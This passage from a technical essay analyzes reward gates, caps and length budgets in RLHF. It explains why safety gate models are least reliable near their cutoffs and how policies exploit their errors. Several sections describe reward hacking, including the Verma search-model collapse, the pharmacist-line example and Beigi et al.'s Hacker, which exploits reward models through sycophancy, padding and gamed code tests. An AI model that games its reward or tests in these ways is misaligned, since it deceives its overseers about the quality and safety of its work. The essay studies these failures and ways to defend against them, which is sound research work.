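In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on the mean cost but try to enforce it more reliably. They use a penalty with a fixed weight that applies only when the mean cost is over the limit. If rewards range from 0 to 1, breaking the limit can gain at most 1, so a penalty of 100 per unit of excess cost guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than 0.01. In practice, they use a moderate weight, which gives a looser guarantee.

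They chose not to penalize individual answers because they expected training against the worst violations to be brittle. Safe answers can therefore offset unsafe ones, and the mean should settle around the limit if safety and helpfulness conflict.

Their cost model restricts how far this can go, because its scores run only from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). With a limit of 0.1 on the average score, no more than 20 percent of answers could score 0.5 or higher. On Safe RLHF's open-ended scale, one very safe answer can offset several harmful ones.

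*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses the separate problem that a sample of answers can make a model look safer than it is. The method extends Safe RLHF with a safety test on held-out data, and developers deploy only models that pass.

To reliably pass a test that requires statistical confidence, a model needs a margin between its true mean cost and the cutoff. Suppose the mean cost must be below zero with 95 percent confidence, and developers test 1,000 answers whose costs have a standard deviation of 10. The sample mean must then be below about −0.52. A model whose true mean is exactly zero would pass only 5 percent of the time, and a model needs a true mean of about −1.04 to pass 95 percent of the time. With 10,000 answers, a true mean of about −0.33 would be enough. Because the test applies only to the mean, a model can still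 pass with a mixture of very safe and unsafe answers.

Chittepu and colleagues mention RAD, another successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Constraining the distribution addresses compensation more directly than estimating the mean more carefully.

### Multiplying scores in a search assistant

For the smooth gate in the RedNote search model, Wu and colleagues multiply the quality score by a factor B, computed from m bottom-line requirements scored from 0 to 1:

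B = [ Π (s_i + δ) / (1 + δ) ]^(1/m)

The constant δ, set to 0.01, keeps the factor above zero and prevents extreme sensitivity when a score is close to zero. It also makes the gate gentler. With six requirements, an answer that fails one completely but meets the others perfectly has a B of 0.46, so it keeps nearly half its reward.

Wu and colleagues compared this reward with a weighted sum of the same scores. These are some of the results, together with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

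| Score | Before | Weighted sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic answer quality (bottom line) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Avoiding hallucination (bottom line) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Format (bottom line) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

Wu and colleagues argue that the weighted sum sacrificed bottom-line scores for other gains, but all three of those scores ended higher than before training. Gating still did better on most measures, with its biggest advantage in the use of evidence, which is not a bottom-line requirement. These scores came from the same reward system that produced the training signal, but human experts who compared answers to 1,000 queries also preferred the gated model.

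During training, the gated model's bottom-line scores rose first, and richness and diversity improved only after those scores had stabilized. The multiplication helps explain this order. With six requirements, raising one score from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reward by 11 percent, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds less than 2 percent. The incentive to raise a score weakens as the score increases but never disappears, so the theory predicts no cluster at an intermediate score. Bottom-line scores close to 1 are not threshold hugging, because they are near the top of the scale.

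### Rewarding good habits only when the answer is right

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a gate that stopped a case of reward hacking. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. At first, the reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The main one was F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The others were a bonus for grounding answers in the search results and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and invalid actions.

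Between steps 500 and 1,000, accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8 to 19.9 percent while the training score rose to about 0.50. The model was earning points for looking well grounded. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Suspecting that answers were being cut off, Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again.

The replacement reward was:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding bonus − penalties)

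Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for good grounding. Verma reports that "the hacking stopped" and attributes this to the gate.

Later experiments partly support this. A run without the gate did worse than the gated one but did not collapse, so the original failure probably had other causes as well. A run with F1 as the only reward collapsed around step 600 after making far too many searches, which suggests the other parts of the reward were useful. All of this evidence comes from one practitioner's work on one task.

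The gate also removes the penalties when an answer is completely wrong. The reward is then zero whether the model searched once or 20 times, so training discourages wasteful searching only on questions the model gets at least partly right.

Hugging is unlikely under this reward because F1 also counts directly, so a more accurate answer normally earns more at every level. If a hard gate instead unlocked the bonus at F1 = 0.5 and accuracy earned no other credit, the policy would gain nothing from going past 0.5.

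Even a smooth gate does not help if nearly every answer has an F1 of zero, since the gate then stays shut. For tasks that hard, Verma recommends starting with supervised training, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier questions.

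## Rewards that stop at a cutoff: caps and length budgets

A capped reward, min(r, B), stops growing once the score r reaches the cap B, so a policy stays near the cap only if something else in the objective favors lower scores.

### What keeps a policy at a cap

Suppose answers in the medicine example earn min(g, 0.8) for safety. An answer that scores 1.6 then earns the same as one that scores 0.8, so all policies whose answers always score at least 0.8 tie. A second reward term can break the tie. One column below adds a helpfulness term, 1 − 0.5g. Another instead subtracts a length penalty of 0.001 per token, assuming that each 0.1 of g takes ten tokens of cautions.

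| Gate score g | Cap alone | With helpfulness | With a cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With the cap alone, the result depends on where training starts. A policy that starts at 0.5 climbs until nearly all its answers score above 0.8 and then gradually stops, while one that starts at 1.5 stays there. Adding either of the other terms makes 0.8 the single best score. The token penalty is small, but above the cap no extra reward offsets it.

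A noisy policy needs a smaller margin here than under an unlocking gate, because an answer just below the cap loses only a little reward. Raising the mean score slightly adds 1 per unit to the reward for each answer below the cap, but it also reduces the reward for every answer by the competing loss, 0.5 per unit for helpfulness and 0.1 for tokens. The best share of answers below the cap is therefore 50 percent for helpfulness and 10 percent for tokens. If the competing loss were more than 1 per unit, the policy would do better by moving away from the cap altogether.

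A KL penalty also breaks the tie between scores above the cap. With the earlier reference policy (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.4), β = 0.1 and only the capped reward, the most common score after training is exactly 0.8, the cap. Scores become more common up to that point because the extra reward outweighs their rarity under the reference policy, then less common because the reward stops rising. About 27 percent of answers score below 0.8, and the rest average 1.03. Reducing β to 0.01 cuts the share below the cap to about 3 percent but leaves the average of the rest at 1.03, because the KL penalty keeps scores above the cap in the same proportions as in the reference policy, as it does under a gate.

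### Stopping a reward where it stops tracking quality

Researchers sometimes want a policy to hug a threshold. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) wanted each part of a combined reward to rise only until it stopped being a good guide to quality. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation.

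The reward had two parts. The METEOR score compares the wording of the model's line with a human-written line. The intent score comes from a classifier that checks whether both lines serve the same purpose, such as asking a question. To measure quality without human ratings, the researchers averaged other metrics of text quality and diversity.

They located the useful range of each score as follows:

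1. Train the model on one score at a time, without a KL penalty, and track quality. In both cases, quality rose and then fell as the score kept increasing. They call the score at the peak the "proxy point".
2. Combine the data and fit a surface that predicts quality from both scores together.
3. Use the highest point of the surface as the pair of targets. It differed from the two separate peaks because the scores are correlated.

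They then compared several ways of using these targets:

| Requirement for each score | What training maximizes | Scores during training | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to its target | Closeness to the reference policy | Approximately on target | Best at the end of training |
| At least its target | Closeness to the reference policy | On target or above | Almost as good |
| At most its target | Both scores | Below target | Worse, probably because training was less stable |

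With the equality requirement, each score has a multiplier between −1 and 1 that rises while the score is below its target and falls while it is above. When the multiplier is negative, training pushes the score back down. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier cannot have this effect because it cannot go below zero.

In theory, the "at least" version should also stop at the targets, since going past them only moves the policy further from the reference policy. But its intent score kept rising past the target. Moskovitz and colleagues had warned that this could happen while training improves the other score. If raising the METEOR score to its target also pushes the intent score past its own target, the intent constraint is inactive and the overshoot is consistent with the theory.

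Setting the targets 10 percent higher or lower reduced quality, and the joint targets worked better than the two separate peaks. The equality version also held up better than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long. This is good evidence that stopping at the right score helped in this task, although the evidence comes from one small model, two scores and an automatic measure of quality. The scores are averages, so individual replies may have fallen far from the targets.

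Multipliers that react slowly remain a problem. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* kept them between −1 and 1 with tanh, a smooth function. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method for comparison but replaced tanh with a simple cutoff at −1 and 1, because tanh kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its constraints.

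### What a cap loses if the score is accurate

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* assumes that the score measures what the user wants and asks which reward between 0 and B leads to the highest average score under a KL penalty.

In its example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on these values raises the share of neutral answers to 23 percent. If a developer capped the reward at 1, both answers would get a reward of 1 and the neutral share would stay at 10 percent. Rewarding the neutral answer with 3 and the slanted one with 0 raises the neutral share to 69 percent.

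The paper proves that the best reward is always a threshold of this kind, with B for every answer above a cutoff and 0 for every answer below it. Making an answer more likely raises the average score only if that answer scores above the average. The best cutoff for each prompt is therefore the average score that the policy reaches under that same reward. The reward does not push individual answers toward the cutoff, even though their average lies exactly on it.

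The researchers tested this by steering the language model Qwen3-8B as it wrote, without retraining it. They used two existing steering methods, Controlled Decoding and ARGS, and replaced the hard threshold with a smooth curve because small changes in score near a hard cutoff can flip the reward. These are the average scores of the answers:

| Reward used for steering | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
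|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Original score | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Capped score | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Threshold at the unsteered model's average | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Threshold at the calculated cutoff | 3.37 | 3.40 |

Under Controlled Decoding, the cap removed nearly all of the gain from steering. The researchers attribute this to the capped score no longer distinguishing excellent answers from acceptable ones. Under ARGS, however, the capped score did slightly better than the original.

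These averages come from the same reward model that guided the steering, so the comparison favors methods that rely on its scores. The capped version of Controlled Decoding had the most diverse and coherent answers of the five. GPT-4 rated answers from the threshold method as equal to or better than those from the original score about two thirds of the time, but the researchers did not report the same comparison for the cap.

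The case for a cap therefore depends on whether high scores still reflect quality. Moskovitz and colleagues measured where quality began to fall, whereas the threshold theorem assumes the score is always correct. The steering experiment didn't retrain any model, so it also doesn't show where a trained policy would settle.

### Two kinds of token budget

Length budgets are the cleanest test of hugging because a program can count tokens exactly and determine without error whether an answer is within its budget.

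Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small reasoning model to follow a length request in its prompt, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." The model has 1.5 billion parameters and solves mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning before it answers. If N is the requested length and n is the actual length, the rewards in the two modes are:

exact: correct − α · |N − n|

maximum: correct · clip(α · (N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

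Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003 in exact mode. With the same α in both modes and a budget of 2,000, a correct answer earns:

| Actual length | Exact mode | Maximum mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1,900 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2,100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

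In exact mode, the reward peaks sharply at the budget, N. Going over is worthwhile only if another 100 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points. The theory therefore predicts that answers will cluster around N, some shorter and some longer.

In maximum mode, a correct answer loses 0.03 for every extra 100 tokens, whether it is slightly under the budget or slightly over. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual slope because a hard cutoff would not provide the signal that training needs. The best length is the point where more reasoning no longer raises accuracy enough to offset the loss. At the budget, another 100 tokens would have to raise the chance of success by about 6 percent of its current value, for example from 50 to 53 percent. Answers to easy problems should therefore end well below the budget, while answers to hard ones may exceed it.

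### How closely models follow their budgets

Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for 700 steps in exact mode, with budgets between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and tested it at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600. Their plots show answer lengths grouped around each requested length, so the budget determined how long the answers were.

The model's average length was close to the budget on mathematics problems, but individual answers varied much more. The root-mean-square (RMS) error captures this variation because long and short answers do not cancel out. The arrows show the effect of 500 more training steps:

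| Questions | Error in average length | RMS error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% → 3.2% | 18.4% → 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% → 10.9% | 31.4% → 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% → 23.6% | 42.6% → 33.5% |

At a budget of 2,000 tokens, an RMS error of 18.4 percent is about 370 tokens, and an error of 10 percent is about 200. On mathematics, the extra training nearly halved the spread while the average hardly changed. Theory predicts this narrowing when variation reduces reward. Accuracy at the longest budgets fell slightly, probably because the model was less likely to exceed the budget on hard problems.

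Another 120 training steps in maximum mode produced a model that solved at least as many problems as the exact-mode model, often with as few as half the tokens. That fits the prediction that answers stop below the budget when more reasoning adds little. Naver trained a much larger model, HyperCLOVA X THINK, for about 300 steps in exact mode to teach it length control, then for about 100 in maximum mode to shorten its reasoning where possible (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025).

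Length control does not always appear so quickly. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) applied the exact-mode reward, with the same α, to a model with 32 billion parameters. One run used budgets from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and another from 2,000 to 10,000. The model became better at mathematics and coding, but its length penalty fell much more slowly than in their tests with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and it never learned to keep strictly to a budget.

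The length penalty is proportional to the average distance from the budget, so long and short answers canceling out cannot explain this result. Jaghouar and colleagues say the runs were too short for the penalty to converge, and they do not know whether a larger α would have helped. The optimum was at the budget in both projects, but only the smaller model got near it.

### A hard limit that left answers far below it

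Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tested a simpler rule. They cut off every response at a fixed length during training and treated unfinished answers as wrong. A correct answer within the limit earned the same reward at any length. They repeated the training with three limits, all on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Limit in training | Average length | AIME (hard) | MATH500 (easier) | Average accuracy |
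|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10,177 | 15,956 | 5,042 | 56.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 4,465 | 1,795 | 55.3% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 2,821 | 1,351 | 52.3% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 2,481 | 1,054 | 49.4% |

Moving the limit changed the length of the answers. But their average length was only 33 to 40 percent of the limit, and even the AIME averages were no more than 61 percent of it, so this is poor evidence for hugging.

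One possible reason is that the model cannot predict how long its reasoning will be. An overrun turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so a model whose lengths vary a lot needs a wide margin. Habits learned on hard problems may also shorten answers to easy ones. But more than 45 percent of responses ran over the limit at the start of training, and more than 10 percent still did after 200 rounds. The averages could therefore hide a cluster near the limit on the hardest problems, which would show up only in separate histograms by difficulty.

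Liu and colleagues got better results by allowing long answers and adding a bonus of 0.5 for correct ones within a target length. When they also adjusted the target to each problem's difficulty, the model's accuracy on AIME rose by 6.1 percentage points and it used 63 percent fewer tokens. When they tried L1's maximum mode, rewards rose steadily during training with a response limit of 4,096 tokens but fluctuated with a limit of 16,384. They suggest that the higher limit leaves too few training examples near any one budget.

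In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) report stronger evidence against hugging. They studied a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that typically settled on an answer after about 1,650 tokens but kept going until about 3,700. They tried reinforcement learning with a separate length budget for each problem, which they gradually lowered towards the point where the model had settled on its answer. This shortened only the longest responses, and a single length penalty for all problems worked at least as well. Their explanation is that one reward for a 5,000-token response gives the model little information about where it should have stopped.

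### Word limits in prompts

Models also tend to stay below a limit that appears only in the prompt. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models to discuss 28 contested topics, five times each, under limits from 50 to 1,000 words and with no limit. Every model's average was below every limit. These are the average word counts for three of them:

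| Model | Limit of 50 | Limit of 200 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to a limit, using 98 percent of 50 words, and Grok 4 stayed furthest below one, using 28 percent of 1,000. Grok 4 averaged 181 words without a limit, but a 200-word limit cut its average to 107, even though its usual answer already fit. A 1,000-word limit made every model write 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as it did with no limit. The models seem to have treated the number partly as a hint about the desired length.

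These limits were instructions to already-trained models, and no training reward depended on them, so the results do not test the theory of threshold hugging. The results are also averages, so individual answers may have exceeded the limits.

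## Why a gate model is least reliable near its own cutoff

A gate model that scores safety or correctness makes mistakes, unlike a program that counts tokens. For familiar kinds of output, most of its mistakes are on answers that score close to the cutoff, which is where a threshold-hugging policy's answers score.

A gate model is least reliable near its own cutoff for three reasons. People disagree about borderline cases, so the gate model learns from inconsistent labels. A small error in the score changes the verdict only when the score is close to the cutoff. Training the policy also favors outputs that the gate model overrates.

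### Borderline cases have noisy labels

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues asked annotators which of two responses they preferred and by how much. They then checked how often the safety model, the gate model in the Llama 2 reward, gave the preferred response the higher score:

| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% |
| Better | 76.3% |
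| Slightly better | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% |

The model did little better than chance on the closest pairs. Touvron and colleagues attribute this partly to subjectivity, and annotators also agreed less often on similar responses. Some of the error therefore comes from the labels, since no model can reliably predict a choice that another annotator would have reversed.

These figures from 2023 are only indirect evidence about a cutoff, because two responses can be nearly tied while both are far from the cutoff, like two flat refusals. In Meta's safety data, both responses were safe in 47 percent of pairs, both were unsafe in 35 percent, and only 18 percent had one of each.

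Safe RLHF provides a more direct figure, because its cost model also classifies single answers as safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues report that the version trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83 percent of test answers correctly. The first round's model reached 95.62 percent on its own test data, but the next two reached only about 85 percent. The adversarial prompts added starting in the second round probably made the answers harder to classify. Crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53 percent of the time.

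A gate model that is 86 percent accurate overall can be much less accurate near its cutoff. If a quarter of the answers were borderline and the model classified only 55 percent of those correctly, it would still reach 86 percent overall by classifying about 96 percent of the rest correctly.

### Small errors flip only close verdicts

Suppose the gate model in the medicine example overrates every answer by 0.05. An answer with a true safety of 0.78 then scores 0.83 and passes the cutoff of 0.8 when it should have failed. An answer with a true safety of 1.3 scores 1.35 and still passes, as it should. Perfect labels would remove this effect only if they also made the scores exact.

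*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern in reward models that judge the quality of recorded speech. It sorted pairs of recordings by the difference in their average human ratings. Even the best model misordered at least 40 percent of the closest pairs, and the error rate fell markedly as the difference grew. This result again concerns the difference between two ratings, not distance from a cutoff.

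Guard models provide evidence about single outputs. They classify text or images as harmful or harmless, usually to block harmful ones in a finished product. Many give a probability of harm, which is *calibrated* if, for example, 30 percent of the outputs given a probability of 0.3 are harmful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one such model's confidence and accuracy move together across the whole range and differ by an average of 4.3 percentage points. If that model's cutoff were 0.5, about 45 percent of the outputs that passed with a probability of 0.45 would be harmful, compared with about 5 percent of those at 0.05.

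The score at which a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe can differ from the cutoff. In Llama 2, 89 percent of the test responses below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe. Unless the risk drops suddenly at the cutoff, many of the responses just above it were probably unsafe too, which would help explain the cutoff's low recall of 0.55.

A developer can reduce these errors by putting the cutoff where few outputs score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) includes a proof for outputs that fall into separate quality classes. If the cutoff is midway between two classes and the score error is always less than half the gap, no error can change a verdict. The safe and unsafe clusters in Safe RLHF's cost scores have a similar gap between them.

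But training may fill a gap in the reference policy's scores. If the policy can produce answers that score inside the gap, and being less cautious makes those answers more helpful, training will make the policy produce more of them.

### Training favors outputs that the gate overrates

Most gate models give the same output the same score every time, so their errors persist, and a policy can learn to repeat whatever earns too high a score.

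Suppose the gate model in the medicine example overscores any answer that ends with "consult your pharmacist" by 0.2. Helpfulness depends on how many cautions the answer really contains, so it equals 1 minus half the true safety. An accurately scored answer needs a true safety of 0.8 to pass and earns 0.60. With the pharmacist line, an answer needs a true safety of only 0.6 and earns 0.70. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the extra 0.10 multiplies the probability of the overscored answer relative to the accurately scored one by about 2.7.

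Early in optimization, the answers that wrongly pass the gate are mostly those that fall just short of the true standard, because they need only a small error to pass and small errors are common. Stronger optimization can also find answers that pass because of rare, large errors.

Selection can produce this effect without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a developer draws N answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyzes a version that first discards every answer that fails a learned safety gate. If some unsafe answers pass the gate and score higher than any safe answer can, the probability that the selected answer is unsafe approaches 1 as N grows.

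For example, suppose one sample in 1,000 is a false pass with a higher reward score than any safe answer. The selected answer is then a false pass about 10 percent of the time with 100 samples, 63 percent with 1,000 and 99 percent with 5,000. Drawing more samples makes the developer more likely to pick one of the gate model's mistakes, even though the model is just as accurate on each sample.

### How many passing outputs are false passes

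The first two causes can be put into numbers. Suppose a gate score equals true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, and true quality is spread evenly over a wide range. The true quality of an output that scores k standard deviations above the cutoff is then centered on its score, with a spread of s. The chance that it lies below the cutoff is:

P(false pass) = Φ(−k)

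If the gate model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the chance that a passing output is a false pass is 50 percent when its score is at the cutoff, 16 percent at one s above it and 2.3 percent at two. Even with the gate model equally accurate in both cases, about 10 percent of passing outputs are false passes if their scores are spread evenly from the cutoff to 4s above it, and about 40 percent are if their scores all lie within 0.5s of it.

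A similar calculation works for the noisy policies in the medicine example. Each row of this table uses the mean score that maximizes reward for a given spread of gate scores, and assumes that the gate model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Spread of the policy's scores | Best margin | Answers that fail the gate | False passes among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.277 | 8.3% | 5% |
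| 0.10 | 0.179 | 3.7% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.107 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.3% | 39% |

As the policy becomes more precise, fewer answers fail the gate, but more of those that pass are unsafe. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement. These figures also leave out the third cause, so a policy that learned to exploit the gate model's errors would do worse than they show.

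False passes near the cutoff may matter less because they are near misses. When all passing outputs lie within 0.5s of the cutoff, the false ones fall short of the true standard by only about 0.7s on average. Touvron and colleagues make a related point about ranking, saying that accuracy matters most when responses clearly differ. Many small shortfalls may be acceptable if harm increases gradually as quality falls, but a small shortfall can be as bad as a large one if the cutoff marks a real boundary, such as the limit of a safe dose or whether a program works.

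### When good outputs are rare

The calculation so far assumed that good and bad outputs are equally common around the cutoff. If bad ones are more common, an output that scores exactly at the cutoff is more likely to be a bad output scored too high than a good one scored too low.

Suppose outputs become half as common with each increase of s in true quality. The false-pass probability rises from Φ(−k) to Φ(0.69 − k), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2:

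| Gate score | Quality spread evenly | Good outputs rarer |
|---|---|---|
| At the cutoff | 50% | 76% |
| One s above | 16% | 38% |
| Two s above | 2.3% | 10% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 4s above | 10% | 21% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.5s above | 40% | 67% |

When the reference policy is unsafe, passing answers under a KL penalty tend to bunch just above the cutoff, and more of them are false passes than you would expect from the gate model's average accuracy.

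Llama 2's published figures show how much a gate model's reliability depends on the mix of safe and unsafe responses it scores. About 44 percent of the responses in Meta's safety preference data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, about 27 percent of the responses that passed the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe. If the error rates on safe and unsafe responses stayed the same, that share would be 5 percent with one unsafe response in ten and about 66 percent with eight in ten.

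The mix also varies between real datasets. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a model that estimates the probability that an AI system's output shows an alignment failure. Its probabilities were close to calibrated over all the benchmarks combined, with an average error of 0.047, but the median error within single benchmarks was 0.168. The model usually ranked outputs well, but its average probability typically missed the true failure rate by about 0.125. A cutoff chosen on the combined data could therefore produce far more false passes on one kind of prompt than on another.

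### Confident errors far from the cutoff

A policy that stays well above the cutoff can avoid false passes caused by small score errors. It can still get false passes from large errors, which gate models make particularly on outputs unlike their training data.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often guard models were wrong while more than 90 percent confident. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models in the comparison, made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model. A guard model with good overall accuracy can therefore still make mistakes with high confidence.

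Reward models can be just as confidently wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a standard reward model sometimes scored the worse response up to 20 points above the better one. A model trained on how strongly people preferred a response, not only which one they preferred, made 35 percent fewer errors and never scored the worse response more than 2.5 points above the better one. On pairs classed as hard, several models trained with a variant of the standard method chose correctly only 32 to 41 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so these errors were systematic, and a policy can exploit systematic errors.

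For some gate models, a score's distance from the cutoff carries almost no information. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also tested a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict, and 99.8 percent of its scores were at 0 or 1. Hardly any scores fell near a cutoff of 0.5, but certain and doubtful cases alike could score 1. When the researchers allowed the guard to flag only 1 percent of harmless inputs, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

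*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a simple rule that a gate model is least reliable near its cutoff. In the study, one language model, the Hacker, was trained to earn high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its flaws. The exploits included agreeing with users who were wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming the tests for a coding task. A second network, the Auditor, learned to detect these exploits from the reward model's internal activations.

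They then took 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85, and compared three ways of telling them apart:

| Average score from | Genuine responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| The Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The first row is weaker evidence against the reward than it looks, because Beigi and colleagues deliberately chose exploits with high rewards. It still shows that many such exploits exist, and a gate with a cutoff of 0.5 on this reward would pass all of them by a wide margin. Among the study's coding samples with a reward above 0.85, 303 responses were exploits and only two were genuine.

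So the rule holds for familiar outputs, whose score errors are mostly small and random. But for outputs that optimization has found by searching for flaws in the gate model, a high score may be no more reliable than one just past the cutoff.

### Labeling where the policy goes

One reply is that a gate model doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, prove a version of this for controllers that try to stay as close as possible to a preferred action. A learned constraint leads to the best safe behavior if it meets two conditions:

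- It permits the best safe action in each situation.
- It excludes every unsafe action that the controller would like at least as much. They call these actions the *critical set*.

Some errors do no harm. In the medicine example, the gate model could wrongly reject every answer with a true safety above 1.2 without changing the best policy, because those answers are less helpful anyway. But if it wrongly passes an unsafe answer that is more helpful than the best safe one, training will favor that answer.

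Massiani and colleagues also show that a controller finds the important errors in its current constraint by following it, because it keeps trying critical actions until the constraint excludes them. They tested this on a simple simulated hovercraft. After 196 samples and four failures, the learned constraint still excluded 43 percent of the safe actions, but the controller's choices differed from the best safe ones by only 2 percent of the action range on average. When the preferred actions were random, nearly all of the boundary mattered, so the method had to learn almost the whole safe set.

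For language models, this suggests labeling the current policy's answers and retraining the gate model on them. Touvron and colleagues did so for Llama 2, collecting new preference data with the latest models before each round of training. They warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on the new kinds of response.

Beigi and colleagues tested a one-time version by retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits. These are the rates of bad behavior for Llama 3.1 8B after reinforcement learning with different defenses:

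| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming the code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor reduces the reward of suspected exploits | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model removed much of the problem, but the Auditor did better. Beigi and colleagues explain that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But they also kept the Auditor fixed during this stage, so its advantage may come from reading the reward model's internal activations instead of only its final score. Neither result shows how well repeated retraining would work.

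The first cause also affects labeling near the cutoff, because a hugging policy mostly produces borderline answers. If each annotator is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 65 percent of the time and a vote of eleven about 75 percent. If annotators disagree about what counts as safe, more votes do not help, and the developer has to decide where the line is and write clearer guidelines.

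### Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty

Another response is to make the gate stricter when the gate model is unsure. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this in two real facilities, a university campus and a multi-purpose commercial building. Their controller chose settings for the cooling plant every five minutes and had to satisfy 24 limits on measurements such as water temperatures.

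It used an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training data. Where the networks disagree, their predictions are less certain. For each decision, the controller took these steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the fixed rules for the equipment.
2. Predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on every limited measurement, using the average of the ensemble.
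3. Add a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to each prediction, and discard any combination whose adjusted value exceeds a limit.
4. Usually choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar adjustment for uncertainty, but sometimes try another one to learn more.

Luo and colleagues also collected measurements under the conditions their new controller reached, and they retrained the ensemble every day on the latest ones. The old rule-based controller had left about ten times as much data, but it had varied its settings so little that the predictions of networks trained on that data tended not to depend on the settings. To try to fix this, they trained only on the new controller's data.

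The controller used 9 percent less energy than the rule-based one at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and it stayed within the limits about as often. Because the live trials were short and the weather kept changing, Luo and colleagues could not test each part of the system separately. It is therefore unknown how much the uncertainty adjustment contributed.

If the uncertainty s is the same for every output, subtracting s from each score is equivalent to raising the cutoff by s, and the policy will hug the new cutoff. In the normal-error example, if its outputs all score within 0.5s of the new cutoff, about 11 percent are false passes, down from 40 percent. Subtracting 2s instead reduces this to 1.3 percent. This margin does not shrink as the policy becomes more precise, unlike the margin that comes from the policy's own randomness.

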